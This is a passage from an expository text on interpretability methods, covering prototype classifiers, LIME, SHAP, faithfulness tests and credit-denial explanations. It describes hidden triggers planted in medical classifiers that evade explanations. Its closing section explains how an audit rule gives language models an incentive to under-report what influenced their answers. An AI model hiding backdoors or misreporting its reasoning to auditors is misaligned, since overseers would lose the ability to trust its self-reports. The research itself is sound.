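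A rectangle can also misrepresent the similarities it summarises. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show a prototype that responds to scattered bits of background. A rectangle large enough to enclose them also includes part of the bird, so a viewer would think the prototype represents the bird. They recommend outlining the exact area where the response is strong.

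### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

If the prototypes explain the classifier's predictions, replacing them with irrelevant pictures should ruin its accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this on ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet that uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. They first trained it normally on birds. For each prototype, they then searched a collection of car photographs for the patch with the most similar vector, replaced the prototype with that patch, and refitted the last layer. The table shows percentage accuracy on bird photographs for three sizes and types of transformer.

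| Network | Bird prototypes | Prototypes from unfamiliar bird species | Car prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With car prototypes, the smallest network's accuracy fell by almost 7 percentage points, but the other two networks lost only 2.5 and 1.5 points. For the most accurate network, car prototypes worked as well as prototypes of unfamiliar bird species. One of the altered networks recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Some of the matches make some sense, such as a black wing with a black car door, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that viewers are good at finding such resemblances after the fact.

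The experiment shows that good accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. One reason is probably the refitted last layer. The similarities to 2,000 reference vectors give a lot of information about where a photograph lies in the network's space, and a linear layer can use that information to separate the species even if the vectors came from images of cars.

The swap doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were wrong. Baniecki and Biecek chose car patches whose vectors were close to the originals, and training a network to tell birds apart doesn't require it to keep car vectors away from bird vectors. When they used a cruder method, which assigned car photographs to bird species at random, accuracy fell to between 68.6% and 77.1%. The swap also requires full access to the model, and anyone who looked at the prototypes would notice the cars if the patches were large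 enough to recognise.

Baniecki and Biecek go further and conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They also planted hidden triggers in medical image classifiers based on PIP-Net. The triggers changed the predictions but did not show up in the explanations. Where security matters, they suggest concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have labelled, such as wing colour, and then choose the class using only those concepts. An attacker cannot swap a labelled concept for a car in this way, but Baniecki and Biecek did not test other attacks on these models.

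### Making prototypes recognisable

Even without an attacker, a prototype may not represent any one thing. Schlinge and colleagues computed 22 measures for the three networks on four datasets and found that a prototype usually matched several different parts of an animal across the test images, though it might look coherent in any single image. Chen and colleagues had proposed deleting prototypes that respond to the background. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on the bird data, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but the remaining prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before.

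They also counted the prototypes that had at least a tenth of the highest similarity in a typical bird photograph, and found 1,348 for ProtoPNet and 68 for PIP-Net. Almost all of ProtoPNet's weights were zero, so each species' total used only about 14 prototypes. That sum is short enough to read, but it doesn't explain why the 199 other species scored lower. PIP-Net did best on most measures. However, all three networks were less accurate than in their original papers, and better training might have improved the prototypes too.

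*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduces YoursProtoP, a method that repairs PIP-Net's prototypes by splitting those that mix two things, such as a head and a wing. It takes the training patches that activate a prototype most and checks whether their vectors form separate groups. If so, it copies the prototype and trains one copy on each group. The rest of the network stays frozen, apart from a brief adjustment of the two copies' weights. A user can also decide which patches belong together.

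Purity is the share of a prototype's top patches that show its most common body part. Splitting ten bird prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. ProtoPNet's purity was only 0.44. In a study with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets, participants judged most of the selected prototypes inconsistent and said that 80% to 88% of the splits had made them more consistent. The participants had just sorted the patches themselves, so they were rating their own work, which weakens this evidence. On artificial images of birds, accuracy declined as the number of splits grew.

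*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) builds prototypes on top of DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels. It has 1,024 prototypes, describes each image with at most 16 of them, and assigns every location in the image to exactly one. A short code records how each part looks in that image, such as the type of wheel. Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 people prototypes from three methods and asked which of four regions in a new image matched each one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

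| Method | Correct region chosen |
| --- | --- |
| DisParQ | 69% |
| PIP-Net | 60% |
| CFM, which names its concepts in words | 53% |

People could therefore recognise what most of DisParQ's prototypes stood for, but they missed almost a third. Using DisParQ lowered accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a linear classifier reached 83.2% with DisParQ's description of the image and 83.4% with DINOv2's.

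DisParQ replaces ProtoPNet's simple sum with a small transformer between the prototypes and the prediction, so nobody can add up the contributions by hand. Pardyl and colleagues estimate them by removing one prototype at a time and running the rest again. Predictions also depend on the appearance codes, without which accuracy drops by 12.2 percentage points, and a person who recognises "wheel" may not understand the code for the type of wheel. Pardyl and colleagues caution that even coherent-looking concepts may reflect accidental correlations in the data.

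### Anticipating when a driving agent will fail

Recognising a prototype is useful only if it helps people anticipate what the model will do. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a program that drives a simulated racing car. They kept the trained program but replaced its last layer with one that uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula to compare the current situation with one stored situation for each action, such as braking or turning left. The car drove as well as before.

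One group of 25 people saw the stored situations as pictures. Another group of 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 scenes. They gave similar ratings to the ten scenes from the usual track, where the car did drive safely. The car failed in the other ten, which had new road types and red obstacles. The group with prototypes rated these scenes lower than the other group, which tended to overestimate safety.

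The prototypes did not also lower people's ratings for the usual track, so they did not simply make people more suspicious. But every unfamiliar scene ended in failure, so someone who distrusted anything that looked different from the pictures would have been right each time, without understanding how the car chose its actions. Testing altered tracks that the car could handle would have distinguished this distrust from understanding. The study also can't show that prototypes work better than other explanations, or even than ordinary pictures of the usual track, because the comparison group saw neither.

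Vamshi and Yang chose their prototypes automatically, by grouping situations that led to the same action and taking a real situation near the centre of each group. When people rated how well each picture represented its action, prototypes picked by humans scored slightly higher than the automatic ones for every action except accelerating. Choosing prototypes by hand may be worthwhile where people can make sense of the situations, but it is hardly possible for a simulated humanoid with 17 joint controls and no picture to look at.

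## Computing feature attributions and testing them

ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarities to get its class scores, so anyone can see how much each term contributed. Most models aren't additive. Ana's loan model, for example, counts low debt only when income is steady, and a guarantor only when debt is high. Any set of scores for her features is therefore an additive summary of a non-additive model, and different methods produce different summaries.

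### Fitting a straight line around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a linear model to the original model's behaviour near one input. It breaks the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph. It then removes parts at random, by deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the model on each altered version. Finally, it finds the linear model g that best reproduces the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original:

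minimise Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here x is the original input, z is an altered version, f is the model's probability for the class in question, and D is the distance between x and z. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the scores, and the user can limit how many are nonzero. With 5,000 altered versions, an explanation took under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

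Ana's case needs no sampling, because there are only eight combinations of features. A feature counts as present when it matches hers and as absent when it takes the other value. The table shows LIME's scores for three neighbourhoods. In the first, all eight combinations have equal weight. In the other two, each feature that differs from Ana's divides a combination's weight, by 4 in one and by 99 in the other.

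| Neighbourhood | Steady income | Low debt | No guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Weight divided by 4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Weight divided by 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

With equal weights, income scores three times as high as debt. In the narrowest neighbourhood their scores are almost equal, because the fit depends mostly on the three applicants who differ from Ana in a single feature. The model approves Ben, who has a guarantor, but declines Carla for her high debt and Dan for his unsteady income. All three rows describe the same model and applicant, so a LIME score means little without the width used to compute it.

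A straight line may also fit badly. With equal weights, the best line leaves 27% of the variance in the model's decisions unexplained and gives Ana a score of 0.75, although the model gives her 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered versions and showing it to the user. The choice of parts also limits what can be explained. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", scores for the presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain that.

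LIME is more convincing when it exposes a feature that should not matter. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. This finding hardly depends on the exact size of the scores, and anyone can confirm it by looking at the data.

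### Averaging over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to avoid LIME's somewhat arbitrary choice of weights. SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. To explain a prediction, SHAP starts from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the output. Since this change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, SHAP averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

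For Ana, the calculation starts from the overall approval rate, 0.375. Each later step uses the approval rate among applicants who share the features revealed so far. For example, learning that her income is steady raises the rate to 0.75. Most of these rates are the precisions of her candidate rules in the search for an anchor.

| Order of revealing | Steady income | Low debt | No guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
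| income, debt, guarantor | +0.375 | +0.25 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, debt | +0.375 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| debt, income, guarantor | +0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| debt, guarantor, income | +0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| guarantor, income, debt | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.125 |
| guarantor, debt, income | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| Average | +0.417 | +0.292 | −0.083 |

The averages are Ana's Shapley values. Added to the starting rate of 0.375, they give 1, the model's output for her. With M features, the general formula is

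φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before feature i.

Finding a guarantor would not change Ana's outcome, though she might read the score of −0.083 as advice to get one. The model already approves her and would still approve her with a guarantor. The negative score comes entirely from the three orders that reveal the missing guarantor before her low debt, because the lack of a guarantor counts against her only while her debt is unknown. The other two scores are just as unreliable as forecasts, since losing either her steady income or her low debt would take her prediction from 1 to 0.

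Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the starting value must add up to the model's output, a feature missing from the input must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They also show that a LIME-style fit returns Shapley values with the right weights on the feature combinations. With three features, those weights are equal for all six partial combinations and infinite for the empty and complete ones, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on those two.

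The proof leaves open what it means for a feature to be unknown. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output for cases that share the known features, but this is hard to estimate, so they often fill in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. Suppose two features always agree and the model uses only one of them. The original definition gives half the credit to the feature the model ignores. Filling in values independently gives all the credit to the feature the model uses, but it requires running the model on combinations that never occur. For Ana the two methods agree, because every combination is equally common.

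Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical as features are added, because three features have eight combinations and thirty have more than a billion. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the usual shortcuts, which are to sample combinations, fit the weighted regression to a sample, or exploit the structure of a particular type of model. A linear model with independent features needs no shortcut, because each Shapley value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

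### Three tests and what they say about Ana

A test of these scores alters the input, runs the model again, and compares the result with what the explanation implies. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*:

infidelity = average of ( I · φ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

In the infidelity formula, I lists how much each feature changes and φ lists the features' scores. The predicted drop in output is the sum of each change multiplied by its feature's score. When an alteration only removes features, the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' scores. The formula compares the predicted drop with the actual drop, and lower infidelity is better.

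Two other tests apply to an explanation that picks out a set of features, R, without using the exact scores. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines them as

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

An explanation does well on comprehensiveness if removing its features lowers the output a lot, and on sufficiency if keeping only its features lowers the output very little, so a low sufficiency value is better. Applying these tests to scores requires choosing how many of the top features belong in R. ERASER either uses the average number of words that people marked as evidence in each dataset, or averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

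For Ana, removing a feature can again mean averaging over its possible values.

| Feature in R | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady income | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Low debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No guarantor | 0 | 0.75 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give different results here, and neither is wrong. An explanation that names only income scores the same on comprehensiveness as one that names only debt, because Ana needs both for her approval. It scores higher on sufficiency, because the model approves three quarters of applicants with a steady income but only half of those with low debt.

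The result of an infidelity test depends on which alterations it uses. The next table compares Ana's Shapley values with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the drops in the model's output from removing one feature at a time.

| Scores | Infidelity, removing one feature | Infidelity, removing one or two features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-at-a-time drops | 0 | 0.021 |
| Shapley values | 0.019 | 0.015 |

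The one-at-a-time scores do better on the alterations used to compute them, and the Shapley values do better when the test includes pairs. Yeh and colleagues prove that, in general, one-at-a-time drops have the lowest infidelity when the test removes single features, and Shapley values have the lowest when it removes combinations of features with the weights that Lundberg and Lee derived. The best score on an infidelity test may therefore show only that the tester and the method's designers chose the same alterations.

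The tests also give conflicting results on real data. The table shows some of ERASER's results for a network that classified film reviews. The last column shows how well each method's scores matched the words that people had marked as evidence.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
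| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each word's representation, scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. LIME did best on both tests, but the scores it gave words matched people's choices barely better than random scores did. Someone choosing a method by how sensible its highlighting looked would have picked attention. LIME did not do best on every task. For a different network, applied to reports of medical trials, its comprehensiveness was only 0.006, compared with 0.046 for gradients.

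### Why the tests conflict

Shanklin and colleagues explain these conflicts by splitting each test into three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the test runs the model. The assessment is the response that counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation is how the test combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight published tests in this form, and the table includes four of them.

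| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of alterations | The scores predict the size of the change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replacing random sets of features, all the same size | Larger total scores go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Removing the selected features | The output falls | Single result |
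| Sufficiency | Keeping only the selected features | The output stays high | Single result |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both compare attribution scores with changes in the model's output, but the choice between them still matters. Doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged but can make infidelity much worse. Correlation is therefore enough for someone who only compares features, but reading the scores as amounts of change in the output requires infidelity.

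Shanklin and colleagues also built a small model for which a different explanation is best on each of three measures: infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use the two features with the highest scores.

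| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The scores in the first row exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but they come last on the other two tests because the first two features do almost nothing by themselves. With only those two present, the output is 1, compared with 6 when only the last two are present. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so this result doesn't come from a feature that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

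Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests measure different things, because scores alone leave unclear what is being claimed about the model. Better measurement therefore need not make the tests agree. Their remedy is to state the claim first and choose a comparison that fits it. If Ana wants to know what would happen if her debt rose, the right comparison changes only her debt. If a developer wants to know which words are enough for a prediction, the right comparison keeps only those words. This seems right, but whoever presents the explanation has to supply the claim, since most software prints only a bar chart of scores. The framework covers only tests that run a fixed model on altered inputs, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model.

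### Choosing reasons for a credit denial

Lenders in the United States have to make these choices whenever they turn down an application and name the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for doing so, which Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They compare the declined applicant with an approved reference applicant and divide the difference between the model's outputs among the features. With two features, D for the declined applicant and A for the approved one, the first feature's share is

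E₁ = ½ { [ f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂) ] + [ f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂) ] }

This is the effect of switching the first feature, averaged over the two possible values of the second. With more features, it becomes a Shapley value measured from the reference applicant instead of an average. The features with the largest shares become the stated reasons. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for this purpose because a line fitted close to the declined applicant may be inaccurate near an approved one.

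Nair and colleagues say that any reference will work, in that the shares always add up. But the choice of reference can determine the reasons given for a prediction. Carla has a steady income, high debt and no guarantor. The table shows how her denial is divided among these features when the reference is each of the three kinds of applicant that the model approves.

| Approved reference | Share for high debt | Share for no guarantor |
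| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana (low debt, no guarantor) | 1 | 0 |
| Someone with high debt and a guarantor | 0 | 1 |
| Ben (low debt and a guarantor) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A lender that had to give Carla one reason could truthfully name either, depending on which reference it picked. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point about real credit models: shares that add up exactly account for the chosen comparison, but they don't show that the comparison was appropriate. Grouping related fields makes reasons easier to state but adds another ambiguity. The notice has to name a reason, but a large share for a group of credit-card fields could reflect a high balance, a low limit, or a high ratio of balance to limit.

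Nair and colleagues mention several possible reference points. Lenders commonly use very favourable values of every feature, though Nair and colleagues consider something like the median more reasonable. Applicants compared with the closest approved point would see the smallest change they need to make, but this point differs for each applicant and depends on a boundary the lender has only estimated. A variant changes only the features the applicant can most easily influence. In their own example, Nair and colleagues use a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

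Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender declined this applicant and help them see where they fell short. A comparison with someone far above the threshold may draw attention to differences that did not matter. The official interpretation of the regulation gives some support, since one of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But the other uses the average of all applicants, and the interpretation requires neither.

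It is harder to decide how to attribute combined effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of heavy credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

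Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and the applicant has both. Changing just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit for it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not recommend a replacement for the Shapley ranking, but they want lenders that use it to justify letting an equal split decide which reasons an applicant sees. The choice still matters legally because American lenders must give accurate reasons. The regulator withdrew its guidance on notices for complex algorithms in 2025, but neither that nor a 2026 rule that narrowed other parts of the same regulation removed this duty.

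### Inputs unlike anything in training

Nearly all these methods and tests run the model on altered inputs, and the model's outputs are poor evidence if those inputs are unlike anything in its training data. The credit procedure combines features from two applicants, LIME greys out parts of photographs, and the comprehensiveness test removes words from sentences.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 16 classification tasks and then replaced every word of the test inputs with a mask, a special token that marks a missing word. Without any words to use, a sensible classifier would always predict the most common class, but the fine-tuned models did worse than that. RoBERTa's original training masked only a small share of the words in a text, and fine-tuning masked none.

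An older solution is to remove the supposedly important words from the data and retrain the model. The altered inputs then resemble the model's training data, but this method takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one in use. The pattern of removed words can also reveal the correct answer, because the explanation that chose the words depended on that answer.

Madsen and colleagues instead changed the fine-tuning. In each batch of training texts, they left half unaltered and randomly masked between 0% and 100% of the words in the rest. Performance on unmasked text did not fall, although training took up to about twice as long and the larger version of RoBERTa was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. In a statistical test of the models' internal states, masked texts now resembled familiar inputs, except in a few fully masked datasets where the test result was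 probably wrong.

They could then test nine attribution methods by masking the top-ranked words in steps and comparing how much performance fell with how much it fell when random words were masked. The table shows results for sentences from film reviews. A positive number means that masking the method's top-ranked words reduced performance more than masking random words.

| Method | Extra damage compared with random masking |
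| --- | --- |
| Search for the most damaging order of words | 56.4% |
| Masking one word at a time | 51.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8% |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | −3.7% |

The methods that use masks did best, and one common gradient method did worse than chance. The first result is partly expected, because the search optimises the quantity that the test measures. The comparison also favours methods that distinguish words supporting the prediction from words opposing it. The result for masking one word at a time fell from 51.6% to 16.6% when the method gave only the size of each effect, without its direction. The experiment can't measure how much masked training improved the faithfulness of the explanations, because the test is not valid for a model trained without masking.

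In their work on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues extended this idea from fine-tuning to the model's whole training. The model learns to fill in masked words, with a different random share of words hidden in each block of text, so it has seen a mask in every position many times. Ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next word, have no comparable way to represent a missing one. To score the words of a prompt, the team uses integrated gradients, a method that moves each word's representation e gradually from the mask to the actual word:

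score = ( e_word − e_mask ) · average gradient along the path

Strictly, the model was trained only on the two ends of the path, because training uses either a mask or a word and never a blend of the two. They nevertheless describe the whole path as made of states that the model was trained on. Masking a word completely and running the model again would avoid the blends, but would take one run per word. The four interpretability measures they report for Steerling-8B concern its internal concepts, not how well the word scores predict the effect of masking.

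Training on masks also can't make the tests agree. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank Ana's features differently even though every combination of features in her model is equally common. A mask shows only what the model does when a word is unknown, just as averaging over Ana's debt shows what the model does when her debt is unknown. Her score then falls by 0.5, but it would fall by 1 if her debt were high. To find out how the model responds to a different word, someone has to substitute that word.

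## Comparing faithfulness across rules, examples and attributions

Ana's rule has a precision of 100%, while an attribution that ranks her steady income first has a comprehensiveness of 0.5. This doesn't make the rule twice as faithful, since 0.5 is the highest comprehensiveness that naming any single feature could have scored. Neither score measures how Ben's case affected training. Retraining without his case might leave Ana's approval unchanged, but her rule would be just as precise whether it did or not.

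The figures can't share a scale because each one tests a different claim.

| Explanation | Claim | Test | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Inputs that meet the conditions get this prediction | Run the model on such inputs and measure precision | Sampling misses exceptions |
| Similar case | The model treats the two cases alike | Compare the model's outputs and internal states | The reader infers the wrong shared feature |
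| Contrastive example | This difference changes the prediction | Run the model on both cases | The cases differ in several ways, and only some matter |
| Influential training case | Training without this case would have changed the output | Retrain without it | Near-copies of the case hide its effect |
| Feature attribution | These parts of the input account for the output | Remove them and measure the drop | The altered inputs are unlike the training data |

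A contrastive example is the easiest explanation to check, because running the model on it once shows whether the prediction changes. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) separate such examples from methods like SHAP, whose scores no single run can confirm. They also note that different kinds of explanation answer different questions. A contrastive example can show a user why the model did not make some other prediction, which a list of important features cannot.

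Measures can also disagree substantially about the same written explanations, as they do about attributions, according to Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*

### Predictions as a common measure

Forward simulation works for rules, examples and attributions, so one can compare them by counting how many of a reader's predictions match the model's. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well an explanation helps a reader make these predictions. The table shows the test for all eight possible loan applicants.

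| Explanation | How the reader extends it | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Steady income and low debt" | Only to applicants who meet both conditions | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| "Steady income and low debt" | The model declines everyone else | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana, Ben and Carla | Same decision as the most similar case | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana's Shapley values | Add the scores of the features shared with Ana | 5 | 3 | 0 |
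| Ana's Shapley values | Also subtract the scores of the features that differ | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's Shapley values | Use only the feature with the highest score | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Interpreted strictly, the rule is right about both applicants it covers and makes no prediction for the other six. A reader who assumes that the model declines everyone else gets seven right and misses only the applicant with a steady income, high debt and a guarantor. That assumption is false and not part of the rule, but it raises the score because the model declines most people.

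With the three cases, the reader copies the decision of whichever case differs from the applicant in the fewest features. The reader gets four of the eight applicants right, but three of those are Ana, Ben and Carla, whose decisions were already shown. Of the five unseen applicants, the reader gets one right and two wrong. The other two are equally close to Ben, whom the model approves, and Carla, whom it declines. If the reader guesses on these ties, the average score is five of eight, the same as answering "decline" every time. Adding Dan's case raises the score to six right and none wrong, with two ties, if the majority of the closest cases decides.

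To predict the model's decisions on other applicants from the Shapley values, the reader must first choose how to use them. Both additive readings in the table start from the overall approval rate of 0.375 and predict approval if the total is above 0.5. Carla shares Ana's steady income and lack of a guarantor, so the simpler reading gives her 0.375 + 0.417 − 0.083 = 0.709 and wrongly predicts approval. The other reading also subtracts 0.292 for her high debt, which gives 0.417, and correctly predicts that the model declines her.

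Subtracting is the right procedure for a linear model whose yes/no features are equally common. It works here because a points system can reproduce the lender's decisions by giving two points for steady income and one each for low debt and a guarantor, and approving anyone with at least three. It would fail for a lender that approved people with exactly one of two features. The totals are also poor estimates of the model's output (Ben's is 1.17), although they all fall on the correct side of 0.5. The same three scores can thus yield five, seven or eight correct predictions, so attributions can rank either below or above the rule.

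The counts also need a baseline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the reader without an explanation always answers "decline", the rule with its extra assumption has a gain of (7/8 − 5/8) / (3/8), or two thirds, and the three cases have a gain of zero.

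### Language models as readers

Testing people this way is slow, so researchers often use a language model instead. In an early example, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) asked two small language models thousands of yes/no questions about unusual scenarios on 12 topics, such as hiring and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 then predicted how likely each model was to answer yes to a new question. Its prompt contained the ten most similar earlier questions with that model's answers and, except in the control condition, an explanation of each answer. The prompt never included an explanation for the new question, which could have given the answer away.

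The contrastive examples were similar questions for which the model's probability of "yes" differed by more than 0.2. Each attribution listed the 25 highest-scoring tokens, from either attention weights or integrated gradients. The models also wrote reasons for their own answers. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4's predicted probabilities and the real ones, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

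| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive examples | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation reliably improved on the control, although GPT-4 could use some explanations. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula, a rough description of the formula reduced the distance from 0.54 to 0.30, and its exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people who made predictions for a sample of the questions also showed no clear overall benefit, though on hiring questions some explanations helped them but not GPT-4. The benchmark didn't test rules.

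The wording of an attribution may matter as much as the method that produced it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A reader model, GPT-5-mini, was given one of a model's answers and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, averaged over the three models.

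| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Attribution: the most important sentence | 13.8 |
| Attribution: the most important token | −0.3 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 2.1 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | 3.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 21.5 |

All three attributions came from the same method, but only the whole-sentence attribution helped much. Attributions could therefore do better or worse than another kind of explanation, depending on the unit and the wording.

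Kim and colleagues built a harder test from three programs that play Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about their behaviour, such as why a program makes a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language-model agent uses tools such as SHAP and a search for contrastive examples, then writes an explanation. From the explanation, a reader model derives five predictions, each stating what the program should do after a particular change to the game. Kim and colleagues make each change, run the program and count how many predictions are correct.

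The paper's own agent, FAX, scored 0.46 for accuracy. It splits its draft into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the game and running the program, and removes or rewrites those that fail. The best alternative, a dashboard of raw tool outputs, scored 0.20. FAX scored 0.17 without the testing step and 0.18 when asked to reflect on its draft instead of running tests. A model judge rated the explanations equally informative (0.90) with and without testing, so the ratings did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

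FAX has some advantage because it checks its claims much as the benchmark does. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare it with an agent that had the same number of extra runs but did not aim them at particular claims. Even with that advantage, more than half of the predictions based on FAX's explanations were wrong.

### When the explanation determines the tests

In this benchmark, each explanation faces different tests, because the reader derives them from what it states. Kim and colleagues warn that an explanation of a few simple behaviours may therefore get easier tests than one that describes a broader policy. In the same way, adding "low debt" to the rule "steady income" raised its precision but left out more of the model's behaviour. (Vagueness is no advantage, since Kim and colleagues attribute the dashboard's low score partly to how little information it gave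 the reader.)

The problem is worse if a model can anticipate which claims someone will check. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. An auditor checks a rating by replacing the rated part several times and counting how often the answer changes. In one example, a model chooses between two job candidates. Swapping the preferred candidate's race and gender doesn't change the answer, but removing the requirement for punctuality reverses it. The correct ratings are therefore 0 for identity and 1 for the job requirements.

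Each check costs money, so an auditor might concentrate on the parts the model rated highest. Zhang and colleagues show that this gives the model a reason to under-report. If p is the rating, Δ the true share of replacements that change the answer, and n the number of replacements, the average penalty for a checked rating is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

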